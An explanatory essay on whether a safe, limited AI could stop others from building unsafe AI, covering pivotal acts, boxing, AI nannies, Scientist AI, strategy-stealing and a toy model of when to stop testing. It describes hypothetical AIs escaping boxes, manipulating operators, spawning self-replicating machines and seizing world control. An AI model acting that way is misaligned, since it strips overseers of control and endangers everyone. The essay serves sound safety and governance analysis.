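# Whether a Safe AI of Limited Scope Can Prevent Unsafe AIs Built by Others

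## The question and where it came from

A scope-limited AI is one whose makers restrict its goals, abilities, outputs or access so that it cannot have large unintended effects. They hope to use a powerful AI, or at least learn from it, before anyone knows how to make powerful AIs safe in general. An unbounded AI has no such restrictions and can pursue its goals in any domain or place and over any length of time.

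An old objection to scope-limited AI is that, even if such a system is safe, its limits apply only to itself. Other developers can still build an unbounded AI, and a single bad one might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### The exchange on LessWrong

The objection and a reply to it appear in *Drive-less AIs and experimentation*, a short thread from the early years of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. The original poster wanted a safe way to find out how powerful intelligence is. They doubted "foom", the forum's word for an AI that improves itself explosively until it far exceeds human ability. They also did not want people to give up on AI altogether if friendly AI proved too hard. Forum members used "friendly AI" to mean an unbounded AI whose goals are good for people, which most researchers would now call an aligned superintelligence.

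The proposed experiment was deliberately small. The experimenters would give an AI the goal of turning a green ball red, tell it to avoid changing the world in other ways, and have it switch itself off when it finished. The poster hoped that an AI with such modest goals would lack the "drives" of the title, tendencies such as gathering resources or resisting shutdown that would help with almost any ambitious goal. The experimenters would leave paint, brushes and a robot within reach to make the job easy. The AI might use them, or it might work out that the least disruptive method is to engineer a bacterium that makes red dye, in which case the experimenters would know the AI was formidable.

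The poster wanted to know how powerful intelligence is because the answer would affect what people should worry about. If intelligence turned out to be very powerful, the first AI might take everything, and the future would depend on whether it was friendly. If intelligence turned out to be weaker, many AIs could coexist, and people could worry about the rules of that society instead.

One commenter who had asked a similar question before shared the strongest counterargument they had heard, that a scope-limited AI does not stop rogue unfriendly AIs from arising and destroying the world. Another participant made the same point, saying that even if you constrain your own AI until it is perfectly safe, somebody else can still make an unsafe one and kill us all.

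In a follow-up, the writer acknowledged that they might have misread the argument. They thought it made more sense as a claim that only an unbounded friendly AI could deal with an unbounded unfriendly one. On that reading, developers face a trade-off. Experimenting with bounded versions of a design before running the unbounded version makes them more confident that they have solved friendliness, but they risk "not taking over the world as soon as possible" and letting someone else's unfriendly AI do so first. The size of that risk depends on how likely others are to discover artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do nearly every kind of cognitive work) once one group has done so, or to use that group's discovery.

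The phrase about taking over the world bluntly describes the alternative to further testing, in which someone launches an unbounded AI and uses it to prevent others from building or launching unsafe ones. The literature often calls this a pivotal act, though "protective act" is a plainer term.

### Three claims in one exchange

Three separate claims are tangled together here, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the others.

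One claim is that limiting one AI system does not limit the systems other people build. That is hard to dispute in this narrow form, but it does not by itself show that scope-limited AI is pointless. That conclusion also requires that someone else is on course to build an unbounded AI and that a limited AI cannot help stop them. The follow-up comment supplied this last premise, and nobody in the thread argued for it.

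The claim also applies to AI that is safe without being limited. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that even if people knew how to build safe superintelligent AIs, it is not clear how they would prevent others from building rogue ones. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the piece welcomed this as a point "currently in want of a champion". Michael Nielsen (2025) went further in a talk on why experts disagree about existential risk from superintelligence. He argued that the danger comes more from the raw power superintelligence would confer, and from lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, than from a rogue system getting out of control. In his view, much alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities and does nothing about the world's vulnerability to them. If that is right, a perfectly friendly AI that does not interfere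 with others would, like the ball-painter, leave the world exposed to unsafe AIs that others build.

Another claim is that bounded experiments are informative. The LessWrong essay *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely* makes a fuller case for this than the ball test does. It predicts that a government-scale project will produce the first AGIs before anyone has a theory of how to make them safe. It compares these early systems to the Chicago Pile, the first nuclear reactor, rather than to Trinity, the first bomb test, because they would clearly be a breakthrough but, with proper care, not an immediate danger. It argues that an AI needs three things to improve itself explosively: permission to rewrite its own code, resources such as time, data and hardware, and enough intelligence to make the rewriting worthwhile. Developers can withhold the code access and the resources, and an early prototype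 would probably lack the intelligence.

That leaves its makers a period, perhaps of several years, in which to study it. They can set up honeypots, baited scenarios meant to catch a malevolent system in the act. They can test how well they can read its thoughts, how badly self-modification damages the constraints they imposed, and whether they can add new ones. A commenter on the essay thought there was no other way to make real progress. Engineers' "provably safe" designs typically turn out not to be safe, because the physical system fails in some way the theory left out. People learned to live with fire, aeroplanes and nuclear power through careful trials and backup measures.

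A commenter in the thread about the ball raised a difficulty with this. Engineering a bacterium takes several orders of magnitude more ability than painting a ball. The commenter argued that experimenters who cannot predict which of the two they will get should not run the test, and that nobody should run anything remotely capable of engineering bacteria without a much better theory of what it will do. So a weak system is safe to test but may reveal little about a strong one, while testing a strong one safely takes some of the knowledge that the test was supposed to provide. There is still a case for experiments, since there is a wide range of ability between those two tasks, but how much they teach should not be assumed in advance.

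The remaining claim is that the balance between testing and haste depends on discovery by others. The follow-up comment mentioned two ways a rival could catch up. It could reach the same capability through its own work (independent discovery), or it could exploit what the leader had already found, through publication, theft or imitation. Catch-up time is the time between one developer reaching a capability and the next one reaching it by any route. The leader's head start is the time it has before a rival catches up.

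A rival that has caught up may still not launch its AI, though, and only a launch does damage. A separate quantity, the rival arrival rate *r*, is the chance per month that a rival launches an unbounded AI, given that none has done so yet. A year of testing adds little danger when *r* is tiny, but may account for most of the total danger when *r* is large. With a few more assumptions, one can calculate when to stop testing.

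Nobody in the thread estimated *r*. The essay on studying unsafe AGI gives some reason to expect a low value and some to expect a high one. Its writer thought AGI very unlikely to come from a basement, a small national laboratory or even a top corporate one, which would make rivals few and easy to spot. But the writer also expected the political will for a giant project to come partly from the threat of unfriendly competition, as in the space race, and imagined planners in 2040 dropping provable safety because it could not fit their timetable. A few rivals in a hurry could raise *r* as much as many slow ones.

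If the ball experiment had shown that intelligence is less powerful than feared, the rest of the world could withstand a rival's launch, and a high *r* would matter much less.

### Ways to limit an AI

"Limited" covers several quite different things, most of which came up in these early discussions:

- Goals limited in time or space. The ball-painting AI has one small task and switches itself off afterwards.
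- Low impact. The AI has the extra aim of leaving the rest of the world alone. The poster's version was to have it model how the world would go if its computer had no power but the ball were red, and then choose the action whose predicted outcome shares the most information with that model.
- Restricted outputs. The AI answers questions and does nothing else. *Neutral AI*, a LessWrong post that someone in the ball thread recommended, has Cyc as its example, a program that stays inert until someone asks it a question, runs a set of routines, and stops whether or not it has found the answer.
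- Confinement. The AI runs in a sandbox, a sealed software environment that it cannot affect. No data goes in without human approval, and perhaps nothing comes out except the results of tests that the researchers fixed in advance.
- Limited ability. The makers leave something out. A hierarchical task-network planner, for instance, can only piece together plan components that its programmers built beforehand.
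- Narrow permitted use. The system itself may be very capable, but its owners control who may use it and for what. A commenter on *Neutral AI* worried that somebody would ask a question-answering AI for the source code of some other, more dangerous AI, and another replied that the owners could control access.

The first two act on the AI's goals, so they depend on how the goal is worded and how the AI interprets it. The others mostly restrict the AI from outside by taking away means or opportunities, and they can fail because of a bug, a careless operator or an AI more capable than its operators expected.

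### Whether the limits hold

One participant in the ball thread could not see why a time limit would be a problem. If an AI follows the specification of a paperclip closely enough to consume the universe making paperclips, why would it ignore the instruction to stop after so many seconds? The question was reasonable, and the reply was that the AI could obey that instruction without the paperclip-making coming to an end. The best way to make as many paperclips as possible before the deadline may be to build self-replicating machines that make them. The AI has no reason to give those machines a time limit, because doing so would not produce any more paperclips before the deadline, so they would carry on after it stops. The original objection, that limiting one AI does not limit any other system, therefore applies here too, except that the limited AI has built the rival itself.

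The paperclip example depends on the word "maximise". In the comments on *Neutral AI*, a participant pointed out that a stationery manufacturer wants a certain number of paperclips, on schedule, at the lowest cost, and that an efficient factory would fill that order far more cheaply than conquering the world first. The person arguing the other side conceded the point but wondered whether self-replicating machines might still be cheapest.

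The instruction to "avoid changing the world" had more serious problems. Vladimir Nesov objected that any AI that exists affects the future, so the instruction can only mean that the AI should control the future in one particular way, which nobody had specified. An AI trying to follow it as reliably as possible might wipe out humanity to secure the resources for not changing the world later. The poster answered with the information-sharing scheme, but admitted that it might also fail, because the AI could make people believe that it had never been switched on and that the ball had always been red. The reply raised further questions, which nobody in the thread answered: what counts as a computer or a model of the universe, how accurate the model must be, and what stops the AI from rebuilding the universe as machinery for making the model more accurate.

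Question-answering systems raise a similar worry about means. *Neutral AI* gives the example of a physicist who asks whether the Higgs boson exists and an AI that turns the Earth into a supercollider to find out. A cap on resources per question would rule that out, but it might still allow the AI to manipulate people into doing the work, since their efforts would not count toward the cap. *Neutral AI* guesses that such mistakes would vary enormously in size and that a few would be irreversible.

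The same author did think that some designs are already safe, but limited: "they can't do much." One example was SemRep, a program the author had worked on at the US National Institutes of Health, which searches medical articles to find out whether anyone has made a given statement. SemRep is useful and nearly harmless, but it is hard to see how it would stop anyone from building an unsafe AI. People also disagree about whether a limited system could ever be strong enough to do that.

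If the doubts about limits are right, the limited AI is dangerous by itself, and the objection about rivals hardly matters. To find out what a limit achieves, we have to grant that it works, so this report assumes from here on that the ball turns red, the AI switches itself off, and nothing else happens.

### Limiting a system and slowing a developer

Limiting an AI is different from slowing AI development. A developer might keep one model in a sandbox while training the next at full speed, or halt all training for a year while still selling its existing models for any purpose. Unilateral restraint means one developer limiting or slowing its own work while others remain free to continue.

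The two questions are easy to confuse because testing usually involves both. If a developer spends six months experimenting on a restricted system and holds back the unrestricted version, it loses six months of its head start. But evidence about one question does not necessarily apply to the other. Tests on a restricted model may show whether its behaviour predicts that of an unrestricted one, but not what rivals do while the tests run. Studies of races between companies or countries provide evidence about rivals, though they usually leave out what the developer who slowed down learned during the delay.

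When one developer limits its system or slows down, other developers are not obliged to do anything. A common rule that limited every developer at once would oblige them, and if it worked, it would answer the objection directly by lowering *r*. The difficulty would then be getting every developer to accept the rule and keep to it.

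## Arguments over whether a limited AI could be strong enough to stop others

Until a common rule exists, a developer with a safe but limited AI might hope to use it against unsafe AIs built by others. The AI could watch for dangerous projects, invent something that blocks them, or fight a dangerous AI after someone launches it. The LessWrong thread assumed that a limited AI could do none of these things. People have since argued at length about whether it could.

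### The weak-or-dangerous dilemma

The best-known argument that it could not comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, he argued roughly as follows:

- Unless something stops them, other developers will soon be able to build an AI that destroys the world, and one of them will.
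- Stopping them takes more ability than people have without AI.
- An AI with that much ability is dangerous unless its makers have aligned it (given it goals that are good for people), however narrow the task they set it.
- A limited AI is therefore either too weak to stop other developers or so strong that its makers must already have aligned it.

Yudkowsky expected other developers to catch up because graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs, are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He guessed that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it as well. An agreement among the most powerful developers would only delay this, because weaker ones would get there later unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. He wrote that a sponge does nothing dangerous, but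 it would not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI would need great ability to stop others from building unsafe AI. If a weak AI could do it, he reasoned, people could probably do it today without any AI. They cannot, because the developers they would have to stop would resist and are about as capable as they are. So an AI that succeeds must do things that its makers could not work out how to do themselves. His example was "burn all GPUs", which might involve microscopic machines that hunt down every chip. He did not recommend this, and called it a mild overestimate of the power needed. He used it to test safety proposals by asking whether they could align a system able to do it. Many fail, he wrote, because they only work for systems too weak to stop others.

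Giving such a system a single task would not make it safe, in his view, because abilities carry over from one task to another. Nobody can build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. An AI that can design machines to destroy chips can also design machines to destroy other things, so its safety would depend on features that its makers must maintain, as with a nuclear reactor's core. A sponge, by contrast, is "passively safe" because it is too weak to do harm, whatever goes wrong.

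Yudkowsky claims that any AI capable enough to stop other developers would also be capable enough to do serious harm. Someone who disagrees can look for an AI that could stop them but is too weak to do serious harm, or can deny that stopping other developers depends mainly on how capable an AI is.

The argument by elimination is the easiest part to doubt, because people fail to do things for reasons other than lack of ability. Inspecting every large data centre in the world would take a great many inspectors and the consent of the governments concerned, but no superhuman insight. An AI could make inspection much cheaper without being smarter than the inspectors. But it could not supply the governments' consent, and Yudkowsky's point about resistance still applies there.

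### Four guardians

A natural remedy is to make the safe AI a guardian that also protects people from the AIs others build later. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *The second system problem*, tries out four kinds of guardian, each with a restriction that people have proposed as a safety measure:

- A bounded guardian has limited abilities, so an unbounded AI outsmarts it.
- A "genie" follows orders but pursues no goals independently. It loses to an AI that can act without waiting for orders.
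- An "oracle" only answers questions, so it could not beat an unrestricted AI even at StarCraft, a fast strategy game.
- A boxed guardian has restricted access to the world, so it cannot stop a rival AI from stealing nuclear launch codes.

The guardian's makers could drop these restrictions, put it in charge of all weapons systems, let it monitor the biosphere and release protective viruses, and keep it safe in some other way, perhaps by having a weaker AI supervise it. Dynomight points out that if the supervision makes the guardian slower, less clever or less well informed, someone else can build a more capable AI without it. Unless the makers order the guardian to stop anyone from building another AI by whatever means necessary, they have to hope that no one can catch up, or that making an AI safe does not make it less capable.

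There is a little evidence that supervision slows AIs down. Tallinn and Ngo write in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* that an AI can be faster than more closely supervised competitors, and that high-frequency trading already shows this effect to a limited extent.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise another problem with boxing in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI under a dozen metres of concrete is safe but useless. If its makers let it talk to a single person, Alice, in the hope of getting new technology out of it, she will have to carry out many steps that she does not fully understand, and the AI will be acting through her. They add that a company that did keep its AI this constrained would lose control of the future to a more reckless one.

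All four guardians lose to a rival AI that is already running, but a limited system could help prevent one from being built. It could detect an illegal training run and report it, and it would not need to be stronger than the resulting AI if the police stopped the run in time. An oracle could do this, and so could a boxed system that only reads electricity bills and records of chip sales. However, this approach relies on people to outlaw such training runs and enforce the law, so much of the protection would come from them rather than from the guardian.

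### Local and global solutions

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) distinguishes local solutions, which make one AI safe, for example by aligning it or boxing it, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. Most proposals are local. A local solution can become global only if something, such as an international agreement, spreads it to every other AI, or if the first AI to use it becomes the only power in the world.

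Turchin and colleagues sort global solutions into four groups:

- No AI. Governments ban advanced AI, or restrict something scarce that it needs. The rarest ingredient they found was the chip factory, with around 200 in the world when they wrote.
- One AI. The first superintelligent AI prevents anyone from creating another.
- Many AIs. A network of AIs polices its own members, on the theory that together they are much more intelligent than any single rogue.
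- Humans inside AI. People augment themselves or become part of the AI, for instance as "uploads", computer copies of human minds.

Yudkowsky's protective act belongs under "One AI". Turchin and colleagues object to it because of how other countries might react. If the first such AI is American, it must stop China from creating another, which could be an act of war under international law. A country that expected this might launch a nuclear strike before the AI was ready, and even the intention to build such an AI could attract the attention of foreign secret services. The plan to build it could therefore cause a catastrophe even if the AI would be perfectly aligned and able to stop everyone else.

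They prefer other approaches. They reject a ban as unethical, because it would forgo the benefits of AI, and as ineffective, because the pressure to build AI is too intense. Among local solutions that might spread safely, they favour Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's proposal for superintelligence made up of many narrow tools with no agent in charge. Such tools could provide surveillance to catch rogue projects. They also suggest selling safety methods as a service, like antivirus software, so that developers adopt them out of self-interest. Developers with no interest in safety could decline to buy the service, so it would reduce the number of dangerous projects but not prevent all of them.

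### The search for a narrow task

In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, another page of the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if a limited AI could stop others, someone should be able to name the task it would perform. They also examine some of the answers they have received.

Senior people in AI once suggested to Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with great rhetorical skill could persuade the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI, and would only ever need to talk. The two reply that if good arguments are enough, people should present them to politicians now. If the job takes superhuman persuasion, the AI has to predict in detail how people will react and steer them towards an unlikely result, and it could presumably do the same to its operators.

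Another proposal is an AI that only outputs mathematical proofs. People choose a statement, the AI proposes a proof, and a trusted program checks it. Almost nobody needs to see the AI's output, so it has few chances to manipulate anyone. Critics ask which statement it should prove to keep the next AI from getting hold of a biology laboratory and ruining the future. It can't prove "I am safe to use", because that is an English sentence and not a mathematical one. Anyone who could define safety precisely enough for a proof would know so much about intelligence that they could probably design a safe AI without the proof.

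Some people respond that a worldwide regime could forbid every AI except the kind that outputs proofs. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this might work, but say that in that case "the proof-searching AI wouldn't be doing any of the work." They compare much of the debate to a shell game, in which people describe an AI confined to a narrow domain when asked about the danger but imagine one that can transform the world when asked about the benefit. Computers surpassed people at chess in the 1990s without much effect on the economy, whereas ChatGPT, which is far more general, made everyone expect a large effect.

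Their remark about the proof-writing AI suggests a test for other proposals: whether anything would still stop other developers if the AI were removed, and whether anything would if the law were removed instead. The proof-writing AI fails because the ban would work equally well without it. Other systems might do better. A ban on large training runs may be unenforceable unless somebody can sift through enormous amounts of evidence about where the chips are and what they are doing, and a narrow AI could do the sifting. Yudkowsky and Soares want a task narrow enough to be safe whose result would save the world. Unsurprisingly, nobody has found one, but making an unworkable law workable is a less demanding goal.

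### A safe and useful middle range

Advocates of Bounded AI argue that a very useful AI need not be dangerous. They imagine a space with a dimension for every ability an AI might have. One region contains the combinations of abilities that would let an AI cause a catastrophe nobody could interrupt. They conjecture that some combinations short of that region could still deliver much of the benefit people expect from superintelligence, and they call this middle range the Goldilocks zone. An AI in the zone would be extremely good at some things and poor at others. If its makers were unsure of its limits, they would also want to be able to notice harmful effects and stop it in time.

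The advocates' best example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which could remove bottlenecks in biology and will not take over the world. A model for drug research could likewise do without the knowledge of politics and society it would need to manipulate people. So the rule about red and blue cars has exceptions, at least when developers train a system for one purpose. The advocates admit that useful and harmful abilities are hard to separate in many fields, including medical research and safety-critical software. They rule out automating AI safety research as a whole, because people understand it too poorly to know where to set the bounds.

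But AlphaFold does nothing to stop anyone from building an unsafe AI. A person could consistently accept both the conjecture, which is about AIs that are safe and useful, and the dilemma, which is about AIs that are safe and able to stop others. On the Bounded AI view, other developers would stop mostly because they changed their minds. Companies might lose interest in racing to AGI if limited systems were profitable enough. One critic replied that a world that reasonable would not already be rushing ahead, and that persuading the leading companies would not be enough, because many others will soon be able to build an unbounded AI. The critic thought work on bounded AI should aim at a protective act, and the advocates replied that they had something in that direction in mind.

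*Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), starts from a similar idea of limited AI but relies on law to prevent unsafe systems. Aguirre defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and uses "Tool AI" for powerful systems without all three at superhuman levels. Governments would cap the computation used to train and run any AI, and chipmakers would build some of the enforcement into the hardware. Because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, governments could apply the limit through them. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability for harm, while safe harbours would protect developers of more limited systems.

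Aguirre's caps would stop people from building AGI even if nobody built a good tool. The tools make the caps easier to accept, since people could have better medicine and faster science without AGI. Aguirre also expects AI tools to help people govern more powerful AI, which is closer to the sifting job. He can accept that an AI able to stop everyone else by itself would be dangerous, because he argues that stopping them doesn't require such an AI. His plan depends on governments finding the political will.

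### AI nannies

The most obvious candidate for a limited AI that could stop others is the AI nanny, which AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed in 2012. As Turchin and colleagues describe it, the nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than a human, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a massive force of robots. It would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to create something better. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making the nanny safe would mean solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI, which is an instance of the weak-or-dangerous dilemma.

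Turchin and colleagues respond by making the nanny weaker. The simplest of their four versions is a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a universal ban on self-improving AI. A more ambitious nanny would rely on a huge store of knowledge rather than quick reasoning. An international project would build it, and its size would keep it from leaking onto the internet. They also consider a police force of many narrow AIs. They concede that a superintelligent nanny would be as hard to control as any other strong AI, but they hope a weaker one could control research while people could still control it.

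The weaker nannies cast doubt on the claim that stopping others takes great ability. It does take great power, but governments already have armies, police and courts. They lack enough attention to watch everyone who might be building something dangerous, and a narrow AI could provide it. Under the test, surveillance and a ban prevent unsafe AIs only in combination, because without a ban there are no violations for the surveillance network to report, and the ban is easy to break if nobody is watching.

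An AI nanny would need authority over the whole world, and some ways of giving it that authority are more alarming than the nanny itself. Turchin and colleagues think this may require a world government, which is unlikely to form peacefully under present conditions. Countries might give up their sovereignty after a visible disaster, such as a computer virus that devastates infrastructure. Or one country might gain an overwhelming military advantage, perhaps from a narrow AI that calculates nuclear war scenarios and finds a way to strike with little chance of retaliation. Turchin has guessed elsewhere that an advantage from narrow AI would last no more than a year. Such a war-planning program could be as narrow as AlphaFold, with no goals of its own, and still be extremely dangerous because of what its owners could do with it.

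### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trace much of the danger to agency, the ability to act on the world in pursuit of goals. They propose a "Scientist AI" that is highly intelligent but has as little agency as possible. One part generates theories that might explain the data and estimates how probable each is. The other uses these theories to answer questions, again with probabilities. When a text contains a claim, the system tries to explain why someone wrote it and separately estimates whether it is true. A system that imitates people, by contrast, may also copy their deceptions.

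Several features of the design should keep the system from developing goals. It trains on a fixed set of data, so nothing it causes in the world can improve its score. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. Users can ask what would happen if its answer had no effect on anything, which guards against self-fulfilling prophecies. It also gives shorter theories a higher initial probability, which halves with each extra bit of length. A theory that needed ten more bits to encode a hidden agenda would start out 1,024 times less probable than the same theory without one, and an elaborate agenda would probably need many more bits. Bengio and colleagues say that the possibility that agency could emerge anyway needs more research.

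If the design works, an AI could be very capable and fairly safe without anyone having given it good goals, which would remove one premise of the dilemma. A Scientist AI's effect on other developers would depend on how people use it. As a guardrail, it estimates the probability that an action proposed by an AI agent will cause harm, and blocks the action if the probability is too high. This protects people only from that agent. Developers who do not want a guardrail will not install one, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some people may deploy dangerous AI on purpose, whether for profit, out of malice, or because they want superintelligent machines to replace humanity. A law could require guardrails, and good guardrails would make the law easier to pass and to obey, but it would have to be enforced against developers who refuse.

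They also want scientists to use the system for research, including research on how to build superintelligence more safely. This develops the reply from the LessWrong thread that a limited system could help its makers build an unlimited one. It would then be up to the superintelligence, or whoever controlled it, to stop any rivals.

Bengio and colleagues explain that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question. They advise against this for safety reasons. The possibility matters for the objection about other developers because a rival who stole a copy could ignore the advice and have a powerful agent without having to develop one.

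### Copying a rival's strategy

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to *AGI Ruin*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a single decisive act by an aligned AI was the only way to prevent unaligned ones. He accepted that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that the world might respond badly even if everyone agreed about the risk.

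Christiano has a separate argument about what happens if some unaligned AIs appear. Suppose they control 1 per cent of the world's resources, and people, with aligned AIs working for them, control the other 99 per cent. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with the same amount of resources as the unaligned AIs. If every group uses its resources as effectively as the unaligned AIs use theirs, then by symmetry each of the 100 parties should expect 1 per cent of the influence over the future, which gives people 99 per cent in total.

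This depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which says that whatever plan an unaligned AI has for gaining influence, a similarly sized group of people can follow an equivalent plan and decide later what to do with the influence. For example, an aligned AI could make the same investments as an unaligned one and pay the money into a different account.

He thinks the assumption is not really true but is close enough to be a good starting point, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. For example, an AI that does not need a living biosphere can threaten to release an engineered plague, and people cannot safely copy the threat. A group with 1 per cent of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. People also want to spend resources on their own lives, while an unaligned AI may spend everything on shaping the future. If people devote only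 a tenth of their resources to the future, an AI with 1 per cent of all resources that devotes everything to it would account for about 9 per cent of the total effort. The philosopher Carlsmith has raised a related worry in a talk, that even if researchers solve alignment, good values may be unable to compete with "locust-like" ones that maximise growth and power for their own sake.

The argument works only if aligned AIs and the people they serve hold most of the resources by the time unaligned AIs appear, so the aligned AIs need a large head start. One reader wondered how the world would reach that point. If people deploy AIs without solving alignment, the unaligned ones will probably hold most of the resources.

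It also does little to help anyone whose AI is safe because it is limited. To copy a rival's plan, an AI must be able to do whatever the plan requires, and each of Dynomight's guardians lacks something that its rival would use. The discussion of Christiano's argument raised a similar problem, which is how an AI that defers to its user's short-term wishes could carry out a plan too subtle for the user to think of. Christiano answered that he meant the wishes the user would have on reflection, including the wish to stay in control of the AI. An AI that can work those out and act on them is already well aligned. So although Christiano disputes the need to stop every other developer, an AI would still have to be aligned to compete successfully in the way he describes. He also notes that in practice a majority can often just stop a minority from doing something harmful, which again relies on rules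 and enforcement.

### Objections to planning a protective act

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objects to AI developers even planning to stop others by force. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one of the other projects will probably cause it if the world lets them continue after someone builds a safe AGI. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously concluded that the first group with a safe AGI should use it to destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch thinks this conclusion does not follow, because the group does not have to act alone. While working towards AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to neutral, influential outsiders who did not believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

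Critch thinks that merely intending a protective act does damage years before anyone could carry it out. A project that plans to sabotage its competitors has to hire people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world. They will find it hard to cooperate with other institutions, and will start to distrust each other as the team grows. If they ever get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them. Staff who leave will tell others about the plan, so competitors will fear for their property and even their safety, and will race harder. If Critch is right that competitors would race harder, a plan to reduce the rival arrival rate *r* to zero would raise it for as long as the plan was in preparation.

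He thinks humanity should develop some means of stopping a runaway AI, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses that destroy hardware without hurting anyone, but that AGI developers should not be the ones to do it. In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggests that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through many separate acts. This would require more coordination than a single act but involve less extreme risk.

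The most common objection to Critch is that he relies on help that may never come. One commenter wrote that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan if nobody can persuade the United Nations to care. Another, in the Alignment Forum's discussion of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, complained that he had not shown that acting alone is harder than getting all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that such an act would need preparation, and that the commenter had ignored the fear and panic this preparation would cause. Yudkowsky denied that the public and politicians would now accept one of Critch's examples, an "AI immune system".

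Another commenter on Critch's post described a trade-off that explains much of this disagreement. Unlimited technical or political ability would be enough on its own, but any realistic plan uses some of both, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other. Yudkowsky expects very little from governments, so the protective act he has in mind requires an extremely capable AI. Critch expects much more from them, so his approach may only need an AI impressive enough to alarm the right officials. How much developers and governments will agree to is an empirical question, which neither man could settle by argument.

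### Surviving unsafe AIs instead of stopping them

A limited AI that cannot stop others from building unsafe AIs might still help people survive them. Dynomight distinguishes prevention from survival using a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which anybody can make a nuclear weapon out of glass, metal and a battery. People in that world would try to catch the bomb-makers, but they would also want to leave the cities. The heavy damage from the most powerful American warhead reaches about 3 kilometres. A circle of that radius would contain about 1,200 people at the average density of the continental United States, 42.9 per square kilometre, and more than 800,000 at Manhattan's density, which is some 670 times higher.

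Dynomight doubts that spreading out would protect people from an AI, because an AI can adapt. If people split into isolated groups of 5 million to survive an engineered virus, the AI could make a virus that birds carry, or attack the ozone layer and starve everyone.

A commenter on Critch's post was more hopeful, suggesting that the project with the first safe AI could deploy vaccines, threaten to shut down any AI that attacked people, and help rivals reach compromises, all without preventing anyone from building anything. Daniel Dewey, whose work Turchin and colleagues discuss, calls this sort of AI reactive and one that prevents other AIs from arising proactive. The commenter acknowledged, however, that safety takes time and money, so a less cautious project might overtake the safe one.

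The expected harm from unsafe AI is roughly the chance that someone launches one multiplied by the damage it would do, so halving either halves the expected harm. Bans, inspections and protective acts reduce the chance of a launch, while vaccines and more secure software reduce the damage and help people survive it. At least one developer has tried to make software more secure with a restricted model.

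Defence suits a limited AI partly because it does not require reaching every developer. A vaccine works no matter who made the virus, so nobody has to find the laboratory or persuade a government to close it. But the defences have to hold against an AI that may be much cleverer than the one that helped design them. If unbounded AIs are as powerful as Yudkowsky expects, no defence from a limited AI will reduce the damage by much, and people can only try to make it less likely that anyone launches one.

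## A worked calculation of when to stop testing and launch

A developer that cannot use a limited AI to stop its rivals can still learn from one. The follow-up comment in *Drive-less AIs and experimentation* weighed that learning against the risk that somebody else launches first, without quantifying either. The illustrative model below uses invented numbers to help show which quantities matter and whether increasing each one favors longer or shorter testing. The numbers are not a guide to how long a real developer should test.

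### A model of testing and launching

A developer tests a bounded version of its AI for *t* months and then launches an unbounded version. If it launched on the first day, the chance of disaster would be f₀. Testing lowers this chance, quickly at first and then more slowly, towards a floor *m* that no amount of testing can remove:

f(t) = m + (f₀ − m)e^(−kt)

The rate *k* measures how fast testing reduces the risk. At *k* = 0.10 a month, each month of testing removes a little under a tenth of the risk above the floor, and half of it is gone after seven months.

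Meanwhile, rivals may launch at the arrival rate *r*. If a rival launches first, its system is disastrous with probability *q*. The first launch settles the outcome, because a good AI prevents all later launches and a bad one leaves nothing to protect. The chance that no rival has launched by month *t* is e^(−rt), so the chance of a good outcome is

e^(−rt)(1 − f(t)) + (1 − e^(−rt))(1 − q)

The first half covers the cases where the developer launches first, and the second half those where a rival does.

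### The stopping rule

Suppose the developer considers testing for one more month. Its own risk would fall by about k(f − m). But there is a chance *r* that a rival launches during the month, and then the risk of disaster is *q* instead of *f*, so the expected cost of waiting is r(q − f). The developer should keep testing while

k(f − m) > r(q − f)

Differentiating the formula for a good outcome gives the same condition exactly. Setting the two sides equal gives the risk at which the developer should launch:

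f∗ = (rq + km)/(k + r)

This is an average of the rivals' risk and the developer's own floor, weighted by the speed of rivals and the speed of testing. When *r* and *k* are equal, it is halfway between the two risk levels. It does not depend on f₀, so a developer that starts with a more dangerous system should test longer but launch at the same level of risk.

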